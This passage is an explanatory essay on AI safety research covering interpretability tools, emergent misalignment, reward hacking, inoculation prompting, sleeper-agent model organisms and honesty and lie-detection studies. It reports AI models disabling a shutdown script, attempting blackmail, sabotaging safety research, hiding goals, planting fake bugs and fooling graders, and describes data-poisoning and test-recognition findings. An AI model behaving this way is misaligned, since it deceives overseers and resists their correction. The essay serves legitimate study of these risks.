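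To build a **probe**, researchers start with a concept, collect labelled examples, and fit weights w so that the score w·h is high when the concept is present. A probe detects only the concept it was trained on, and it may pick up information that the model stores but never uses.

A **steering vector** is a direction v that researchers use to change a model's behaviour rather than read its state. As the model runs, they add a multiple of v to its activations, replacing h with h + αv. One way to get v is to subtract the activations for one sentence from those for another, as Anthropic has done with "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

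### What the two projects would do against each threat

Partial tools work fairly well against misuse because there are many known dangerous requests to train on. Google DeepMind points to work by Cunningham and colleagues in which probes were good at detecting misuse of leading models. Probes use little enough compute to act as a first filter. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 requests, nearly all of them harmless, but a slower, more accurate monitor would then have to read only about 1% of the traffic.

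Complete reverse engineering would add less here. Even a model proven to follow its users' instructions faithfully could help a terrorist. Knowing every feature might not reveal the danger either. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asks whether a feature that responds to guns means a system is dangerous or just able to recognise a gun. He thinks dangerous properties, such as the ability to hack, belong to the whole system's behaviour, not its parts.

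If the danger is that a model games its measure of success, fully understanding a coding model would show whether it is trying to write working code or to pass tests. Partial tools might catch it faking a result, and they can also influence training. In a technique called CAFT, researchers remove an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so the model has to learn a solution that doesn't rely on it. Google DeepMind's team likes this kind of work but warns that enough training pressure defeats any such intervention.

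Full and partial interpretability differ most in what they can do about scheming. A complete account of the network could show that the model isn't scheming, which behavioural tests can't do because a patient schemer might pass them all. Partial tools can only fix particular tests or investigate particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning it wants enough evidence to explain one suspicious action, not proof that the model is safe.

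Neither project offers much against a sharp left turn. A probe fitted to a model's concepts before the turn may not work on its concepts afterwards, and even a complete analysis would describe the network as it was before it changed. There may also be nothing to find beforehand. Hubinger compares a deceptive model that has never had a chance to seize power to a factory cleaning robot, which has no reason to plan what it would do in a jungle. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expects tools to survive modest updates to a model and to need rebuilding only after further training that amounts to a sizeable fraction of the original. A sharp left turn might well involve that much change.

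### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the best-known success for partial tools, the experiment Amodei mentioned in which altering a model's internal state made it behave worse. Researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody was logging its actions. It misbehaved in none of them, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

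The researchers chose 14 vectors they suspected of representing this recognition, ten from sparse autoencoders and four from contrasting sentences, and steered the model away from each in turn. All 14 made the model mention testing less often. The most effective ones made it misbehave in 8–9% of scenarios, and most of the others in 1–5% or none. Ten random autoencoder features, applied at the same strength, produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

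The common summary of this, a rise from 0% to about 8%, uses the top of a range of results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. The samples are also small. Eight failures in 100 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and no failures in 100 with a rate as high as 3%.

The effect also varied between tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crime, it stayed at zero with every vector. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was "genuinely fairly aligned" and that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The researchers couldn't rule out that some vectors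 also represented something other than test recognition, such as ethical behaviour, or that steering had slightly damaged the model's reasoning.

The interpretability tools helped by showing that a perfect score was partly an artefact of the test. But the model had already written that it suspected it was being tested, so anyone reading the transcripts could have known there was a problem. The tools added evidence that recognising the test changed how the model behaved.

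### Words the model might say

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a new way to read activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. The researchers average this over a thousand ordinary prompts:

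J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all later positions t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, even if the model never says them. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using these representations still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

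The researchers tried the lens on a scenario where Sonnet 4.5, reading a company's emails, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words connected with testing, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13. The 180 runs covered only six versions of the scenario, and in most runs the model still refused, giving ethical reasons.

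The lens also picked up gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code, failed, and planted a false one to report. The word "panic" appeared on the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything suggesting deception.

Two further experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As this model began answering ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words like "secretly" and "fraud", but it showed almost no such words in a clean version of the model. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed nothing unusual in either version. The second model had learned to exploit biases in the automatic graders used in training, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words for this model even when the question was about arithmetic, and never appeared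 for the comparison model.

The results are striking, but the researchers knew what they had planted and which words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice two suspicious words in a list of 25. The method also works poorly for concepts that have no single-word name. And the researchers don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through these representations, since a well-practised bad habit might run automatically without them. A scheme that training had reinforced thousands of times could be such a habit.

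Test recognition persists in newer models. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Comparing the tools with ordinary questioning

An interpretability tool may reveal only what a few well-chosen questions to the model would also reveal. Researchers test for this with auditing games. They plant a hidden behaviour in a model, have an investigator (often another AI system) look for it with and without access to the model's internals, and compare the success rates.

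In *AuditBench* (2026), the most successful investigators used tools that only sent the model prompts and read its answers. Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the hidden behaviour from invented documents, and made almost no difference for models trained another way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions. All three internal tools helped investigators find a racial bias, but steering lowered the recovery of an age bias by 0.21.

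Interpretability tools can also seem more useful than they are. *Pando* (2026) notes that an apparent gain may come from asking better questions, so it compares each tool with plain prompting on the same budget. When a model explained its behaviour honestly, prompting matched or beat every internal method. Internal access helped only when a tool singled out the features that drove the model's decision.

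A schemer wouldn't explain itself honestly, so these games may understate how useful internal tools are against scheming. Companies also train commercial models heavily to sound helpful and harmless. That training may change the answers more than the internals, which would make answers a poorer guide in real products than in the games. But the games could also overstate the tools' usefulness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results depend a lot on how researchers planted the behaviour, and that nobody knows whether the gains carry over to behaviour that arose naturally.

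### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering models. It now measures its progress on concrete tasks chosen to stand in for a safety problem, using current models, and tries the simplest method first.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. Those scores improved, but the team couldn't say how the improvement was useful. It learned more from concrete tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, and they didn't beat simple steering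 vectors at suppressing test recognition in Sonnet 4.5. Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoders detected personal information better than ordinary methods, but ordinary methods did better when the data was all in English.

The team concluded that autoencoders didn't justify the amount of work the field was putting into them, but it still values them for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to find that models keep track of which people and places they know facts about.

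Complete understanding also came to look further away. Larger autoencoders found new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so there was no sign that the concepts would run out. Meanwhile, models had started to show behaviour that researchers had previously only predicted, such as recognising when they were being tested, and the team thought very powerful AI might arrive soon.

One of its own investigations shows why it now tries simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told that it would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they said clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied. They never needed to look at the activations.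 (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

### The dispute over the ambitious aim

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but he changed his mind before the team announced its new direction. He thinks people who make that argument rightly distrust behavioural tests but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Existing interpretability tools are noisy, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't know that she hasn't missed it. He doubts that either approach will reach anything like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, at least without a breakthrough or help from automated researchers. He wouldn't try to predict what "thousands of years" of such researchers' work might achieve.

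He still thinks interpretability tools are worth having, because their mistakes differ from those of other methods. If behavioural tests miss 20% of scheming models and an interpretability tool misses 60%, the two together miss 12% if their errors are independent. If the interpretability tool catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, the two together still miss 20%.

One proposed answer to the problem of proving a negative is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a network could discard the rest and run only the part they understood. Nanda replied that features may not mean quite what their labels suggest, and that a superintelligence might use the gaps to get something past researchers. He was more worried about whether anyone could reach that level of understanding.

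Segerie was skeptical of interpretability in 2023, pointing to a study in which researchers refined their explanation of a tiny two-layer network four times and still recovered only 86% of its performance. He also predicted that if a company ever announced it had found deception in a model, it would probably have done so by ordinary prompting. This prediction has held up fairly well. Researchers first learned that Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests from what it wrote, though they have since used the Jacobian lens to find signs of deception that weren't in the text.

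Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, left interpretability off his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He called the outcome at Google DeepMind entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's deference to a few admired researchers. He prefers representation engineering, which starts with a high-level concept such as honesty and looks for it in the activations, without trying to explain the network piece by piece. So he objects to complete reverse engineering, not to probes or steering vectors.

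Defenders of the ambitious aim say that these critics judge research by the wrong standard. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that nobody can say in advance how a major scientific discovery will be useful, and asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had been required to. He also complains that much of the safety field no longer aims at anything that could solve misalignment. Another defence is that about half the value of interpretability lies in clarifying concepts such as goals and deception, which Wentworth also thinks researchers need. On that view, a tool's score in an auditing game leaves out much of interpretability's value.

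Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered Ngo that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many researchers think such improvements can reduce the risk substantially. Nanda agreed, adding that a large breakthrough might reduce it even more or might never come. Nanda's team wants ambitious work to continue, but thinks curiosity already draws too many researchers to it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical.

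### Which version is broad and which is decisive

Interpretability is broadly useful in the form of partial tools, which help somewhat against misuse, gaming and scheming, but probably not at all against a sharp left turn. They aren't decisive against any of these threats. In the auditing games, they improve on ordinary questioning by a few percentage points at best, and they sometimes make results worse.

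Complete reverse engineering could be decisive against scheming and would also help against gaming, so it is the only version of interpretability that might be both broadly useful and decisive. But these benefits depend on success, and nobody has come close to fully reverse engineering a model that people use. Success would also add to Segerie's worry that interpretability could make models more capable.

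Suppose scheming is the danger, and complete reverse engineering would remove 10 points of risk, while partial tools would remove 1 point and are almost certain to work. Someone worried about scheming should then choose the ambitious project if she thinks it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding in time. Ngo and Nanda disagree largely about that chance and about whether partial tools will ever remove more than 1 point. The choice is easier for someone worried about misuse, because a certificate that the model obeys its users would do little for her, and a probe that takes little compute already helps somewhat.

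## Understanding how training shapes a model's behaviour

Interpretability examines a finished model. The other half of understanding models is working out how training produced their behaviour, especially how a habit learned in one setting carries over to another, which researchers call generalisation. They usually study it by fine-tuning a trained model, which means briefly training it further on a small set of examples. They then test it on something the examples didn't cover.

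This work may be useful across threat models because training drives most of a model's safety properties, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out. Training could produce a refusal to help with weapons, a habit of gaming tests or a hidden long-term goal. Developers can train on only a small sample of the situations a model will meet, so a researcher concerned with any of these needs to predict what the model will do in the rest. In 2023, Anthropic described two possible explanations for a model playing a deceptive AI. The model may be repeating text close to something in its training data, or deception may have become part of how it represents AI assistants in general. A single conversation might not show which explanation is correct.

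### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests in which the assistant's reply contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues put the share of misaligned answers at 20%, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

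Betley's group also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither misbehaved broadly in the original tests, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. The motives that the code implied the assistant had seem to matter too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected.

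Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on the study, explained it to Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026. A chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and fine-tuning changes the character. Two characters would fit the insecure code, one who is malicious in general and one who is malicious only when writing Python. A rough version of the argument uses Bayes' rule:

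P(general | code) / P(Python only | code) = [P(code | general) / P(code | Python only)] × [P(general) / P(Python only)]

If both characters always write insecure code, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the examples don't favour either one. Their relative likelihood then depends only on how common each character was in the text the model first learned from. If general villains were 50 times as common there, the general villain is 50 times as likely. When the user wants insecure code for a class, an ordinary helpful assistant would write it too, and that character is far more common than either villain.

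Evans doesn't claim that this explanation is complete, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours. OpenAI's replication gives it some support, because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". But the explanation doesn't account for why most of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival explanations based on the intent the data implies or on properties of the training process, and treats the question as open. It also reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

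*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training sooner. In a second test with medical data, stopping early kept the effect from spreading to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

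### Cheating that spreads

Companies train commercial models on coding tasks with flawed graders, which can lead to reward hacking, or earning the reward by cheating. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the effects. The researchers gave a model information about possible cheats, then trained it with rewards on coding tasks that allowed them. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals.

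In one test Evans describes, a user asked the model about its goals. It reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then answered that it aimed to be a helpful, harmless assistant. In another, researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, and it tried to sabotage the work. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations brought misalignment to zero on tests that looked like chats, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks with tools.

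The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called **inoculation prompting**. The model still learns to cheat, but Dubiński's group reports that the technique cut the wider misalignment by 75–90%. The reasoning is similar to that behind the classroom control in the insecure-code study. Text written by people presumably links cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions takes on more of that character than one that learns to cheat with permission. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

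In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the problem and the remedy at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 coding problems wrong, so that models had to cheat to pass. The models cheated in nearly every final answer. They also did worse on most of the ten measures of misalignment, including whether they would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

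In these runs, misalignment rose as soon as cheating did, so stopping training early would have helped only if it happened before the model learned to cheat. The finding isn't settled for other models. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation, and some teams have trained open models to cheat reliably without seeing much wider misconduct.

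### Remedies that hide the problem

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only make it harder to find. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and its advice on making money in the maritime industry could include stealing cargo.

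| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% (fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% (answer formatted as code) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near 0% | 0.41% (answer formatted as code) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% (question framed as class material) |

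The last row corrects the original study, whose classroom control had looked clean. With GPT-4o it still looked nearly clean, at 0.3%. The Bayes' rule argument can accommodate these results if it includes a character who is malicious only in certain settings. Good chats are evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but little evidence against one who behaves badly only when code is involved.

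Inoculation had the same weakness. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they reused that prompt on unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. In a different model, including written reasoning in the examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's method uses the model's own outputs and includes its reasoning, which may be partly why it works better. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test training by reward.

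These inoculation figures come from repeating the training prompt word for word, which a user is unlikely to do by accident. The fishing trip is the more worrying cue, because any user might mention one and few testers would think to test for it.

Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model before training it on flawed coding tasks. They first trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after training on the coding tasks, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs compared with 0.25–0.36. Documents that taught the model a new link, between reward hacking and a particular style of ethical reasoning, did have an effect that carried through later training. They conclude that this method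 can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one, at least at this scale and in the one model they tested.

### Model organisms

Most of these experiments use **model organisms**, models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

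A model organism can show that a failure is possible and which conditions make it more likely. It can also be used to test a remedy, because researchers know the flaw is there. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared, and found that the behaviour could survive several standard kinds of safety training. This gives companies a reason not to rely on such training to remove hidden triggers.

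Deliberately inducing a flaw can't show how often it would arise in a model that nobody had tampered with. The sleeper agents misbehaved because researchers trained them to, so they provide evidence about removing deception but little about where it would come from. The reward-hacking study is closer to natural conditions because the misconduct spread without anyone training it directly, but the researchers still supplied the information about cheats.

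A planted flaw may also respond to a remedy differently from a natural one. Jose and Stastny's model passed every test of whether it had absorbed the planted idea, yet later training affected it as if the old association were still in place. Researchers often build model organisms from invented documents in the same way, so a remedy that works on one of them may work only because the planted flaw was shallow.

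### The breadth claim, threat by threat

The research helps most directly against models that cheat to score well on a measure. It identified one way that cheating can lead to worse behaviour, and a simple technique, inoculation, that makes this less likely. But inoculation doesn't stop the cheating itself and can make a model learn to cheat faster. A technique that only stops cheating from leading to worse behaviour might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

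On scheming, the experiments show one way ordinary training could produce a model that misstates its goals. They also show that a model may pass standard tests only because nobody tried the right cue. Knowing this doesn't reveal the cue, but *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explores one possible way to find it, by testing whether the mathematical traces of harmful outputs match those of the training examples that led to them.

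The case for this research is weaker when the threat is human misuse, because an obedient model that helps a terrorist may have generalised exactly as its developers hoped. The research still matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and to anyone worried about tampering with training data. Evans and his colleagues trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Hitler's biography, and the model began to identify as Hitler. A filter checking one example at a time would probably have passed them all. Attackers could also learn from this experiment.

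Evans's team gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls, most strongly when both had started from the same base model. This is relevant to harm from many systems together because companies routinely train cheaper models on the output of larger ones. A flaw could therefore spread to many products without appearing in any text that a person would question. The finding doesn't address the economic drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without a flaw in any system.

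The remaining case is a system that gains new abilities outside training, perhaps by reasoning for longer, keeping notes between tasks or building better tools. Experiments on training could show which dispositions it started with, but not whether they would hold as it became more capable, which Soares doubts. If it gained the abilities during training, this research would at least cover the question.

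### Whether the results carry over

Critics can point out that the findings vary even among current models. The effect of training on insecure code depends on a model's size and on when training stops, and the leading explanation assumes that the model plays characters it learned from human text. A future system shaped mostly by rewards might behave less like a character. Evans himself thinks most sophisticated behaviour in current models comes from such characters, but that reward hacking may reflect a drive that isn't fully part of the assistant character.

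Researchers can repeat the experiments on each new generation of models, and the methods may stay useful after the specific results go out of date. Researchers may also get better at predicting the effects of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its activations beforehand. Evans adds that larger models still appear to develop emergent misalignment and can do more damage when they do.

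Some results also depend less than others on transferring to new models. One example is enough to show that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave on a cue. But evidence that inoculation works applies to particular models and training methods, so a developer would have to check it again each time. Evans sees a further difficulty in using these findings to train good behaviour. He expects that narrow training in ethical behaviour would also affect behaviour more broadly, but developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour, with almost no exceptions, while there are many ways to be bad.

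Repeating the experiments becomes harder as models become more dangerous. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't plan to train harmful tendencies into models capable of serious harm, so researchers would have to extrapolate to those models from weaker ones.

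## Honesty and lie detection as broadly useful problems

If developers could rely on a model to answer questions honestly, they could ask it about the habits it picked up in training instead of searching for the cues that trigger them. Honesty training and lie detection both work towards this, and progress on one helps the other. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, points out that an honest version of a model can judge the original's answers, and that a good enough lie detector might supply the reward for honesty training.

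### Honest, accurate and open

Evans calls a system honest if it asserts only what it believes. A model that believes the Earth is flat is honest but wrong when it says so. If it says the Earth is round to do better on a science quiz, its answer is accurate but dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A model that knows more does better on such tests, even if it doesn't lie less.

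Openness is a third property, which means volunteering what matters. A model could answer every question honestly and never mention a security hole that nobody asked about. Evans asks for candour, but he means only a willingness to answer questions. Most honesty research doesn't study omissions. Ren's group counts only false statements, and a lie detector has nothing to score if the model asserts nothing false.

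It isn't obvious what a language model believes. A model might predict that a scientist would answer yes to a question and a layperson would answer no, and Evans asks whether that model knows the answer is yes. Researchers mostly settle for a working definition, under which a model believes whatever it says consistently when nothing in the conversation pushes it towards another answer.

They also define lying differently. For Ren's group, a lie contradicts the model's belief and is meant to convince somebody. Wang's group doesn't require an intent to convince, so if a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model says Toronto, that counts as a lie. Wang and colleagues chose this definition because it covers exactly the falsehoods that someone could in principle catch with access to the model alone, and overseers may have nothing else to rely on once a model knows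 far more than they do.

### The argument for breadth

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, made an early version of the case. Norms and laws against fraud, perjury and defamation restrain human liars, and the paper proposed more precise standards for AI systems. In a call for research proposals that builds on the paper, Evans applied the idea to alignment. Some actions of an advanced system will have consequences too complicated for people to judge, so human ratings of them will be a poor training signal. If the system honestly reports what it expects its actions to do, developers can include that report in the reward. More speculatively, they could ask the system how it would behave in situations it has never encountered.

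Wang's group imagines a "truth serum" that turns any model into an honest one. Even if the honest version were a bad product, perhaps because it refused to write fiction, its developers could use it in-house to audit the original. They could ask it about the original's plans and mistakes, and whether the original had deliberately underperformed on a safety test or recognised that it was being tested. Researchers with quite different threat models would want those answers.

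In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a harder version of the problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its usual example is an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible action. If an action tampers with the cameras, the forecast video looks fine even though the predictor has information that something is wrong. ARC wants a second part, the reporter, to pass that information on.

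People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check. On those questions, a reporter that translates what the predictor knows would do as well as one that works out what a person watching the video would conclude. The two disagree only in the cases that matter, when the cameras mislead.

ARC restricted the goal to "straightforward" questions that have an unambiguous answer the model knows. It offered prizes for solutions, assessed 30 proposals from 25 people, and paid a total of $70,000 to eight of them. A later ARC post described further approaches, each with one or two counterexamples that its author thought would break it. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that success in even the most straightforward cases would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely.

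*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, an Alignment Forum reply to *Truthful AI*, accepts that some research on truthfulness is worthwhile but suggests that it is probably an inefficient use of talent.

### Lying under pressure

MASK, the benchmark by Ren's group, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable proposition, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, with a situation that gives the model a reason to lie about it, such as a job protecting somebody's public image. The researchers record the model's answer in that situation, then ask about the fact neutrally three times, adding two related questions if the answer is a yes or a no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a contradicting answer under pressure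 as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, they record no belief and no lie.

In the main comparison, models lied on between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). These models date from early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models lie.

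The scoring makes models look more honest than they are. A model's honesty score is 100% minus its share of lies, so it also gets credit for dodging a question or having no consistent belief. No model gave a plainly honest answer more than 46% of the time, so at least 27 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73 points came from evasion, refusal or missing beliefs. The scoring may also partly explain why larger models get lower scores. They hold consistent beliefs more often, and a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition.

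To check the labels from their automatic pipeline, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the pipeline 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true, and its replies matched the pipeline's label in 83.6% of cases. Telling a small model, Llama-2-7B, to be honest raised its score by 12 points, which suggests that some of the lying was closer to playing an assigned part than to deceit.

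### Training models to own up

Wang's group compared methods on MASK and four other settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks the right tool for capturing Wi-Fi passwords when the question sounds defensive, but the wrong one when the user says he wants to steal a neighbour's password. In the other three, researchers had trained a model to hide something. The first model hid its skill at maths unless a password appeared in the prompt. The second obeyed instructions written in a simple cipher but denied knowing of them, and the third concealed its goal of pleasing automatic graders.

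The researchers allowed no training examples from these settings, because honesty matters most where people can't check the answers and so can't label lies for training. They trained each model to admit dishonesty in unrelated situations. In one example, a car-repair assistant instructed to play down safety problems tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal, then admits that the advice wasn't honest when he asks.

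This raised average honesty across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and a prompt calling for honesty raised it further to 65%. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers kept only the multiple-choice questions that Claude had got wrong under pressure.

Detecting lies improved less. The study scores detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random truth, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its own quoted answer contained falsehoods scored 0.82, and asking the honesty-trained version scored 0.88. Probes and steering did worse than plain questions. Most detectors also flagged about 5% of answers to ordinary requests. The researchers couldn't tell how many of these were false alarms, because some flagged answers did contain errors that the model could recognise.

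The hidden goal was the hardest thing to elicit. Honesty training got an honest answer 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting. But an auditor can ask more than once, and if each prompted answer had an independent 10% chance of being honest, at least one of four answers would be honest about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and at least one of 32 about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that four prompted tries roughly matched one answer from the honesty-trained model. Asking repeatedly helps only if the auditor can test a confession, since she will also have several denials.

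In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, and then a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists what the answer was supposed to do and whether it did so, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and that reward never affects the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore gain reward by admitting that it cheated, without losing any reward for its answer.

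In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths but put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

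In a further experiment, researchers used a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, and their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, however, until it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one that satisfies a grader. This may not hold for a more capable model, and the experiments were small. Confessions also don't prevent bad behaviour, and most failures to confess happened because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

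### Whether the model knew better

All of these results depend on the assumption that the model believed something other than what it said, and the support for that assumption varies a lot. The model that obeys a cipher must be able to read it, which contradicts its denial. The evidence is weaker for the maths model, because without the password it usually gets the answer wrong and may not know better at that moment. Wang's group had it write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones.

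OpenAI's method compares the model's confession with what the model did, then examines the failures for signs of confusion, without first establishing what the model believes.

*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that this problem makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether they were positive or negative. The accompanying post borrows an example from Smith and colleagues. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or might produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposedly hiding. The builders had generally checked that the behaviour appeared, but not that the model held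 a contrary belief. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models of their own and verified the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

Marks and Nanda (2026) avoid planted lies by using open models from Chinese developers that censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have the relevant knowledge. These false answers are closer than planted lies to how dishonesty might arise in a commercial product, but occasional correct answers are weaker evidence of belief than consistent ones.

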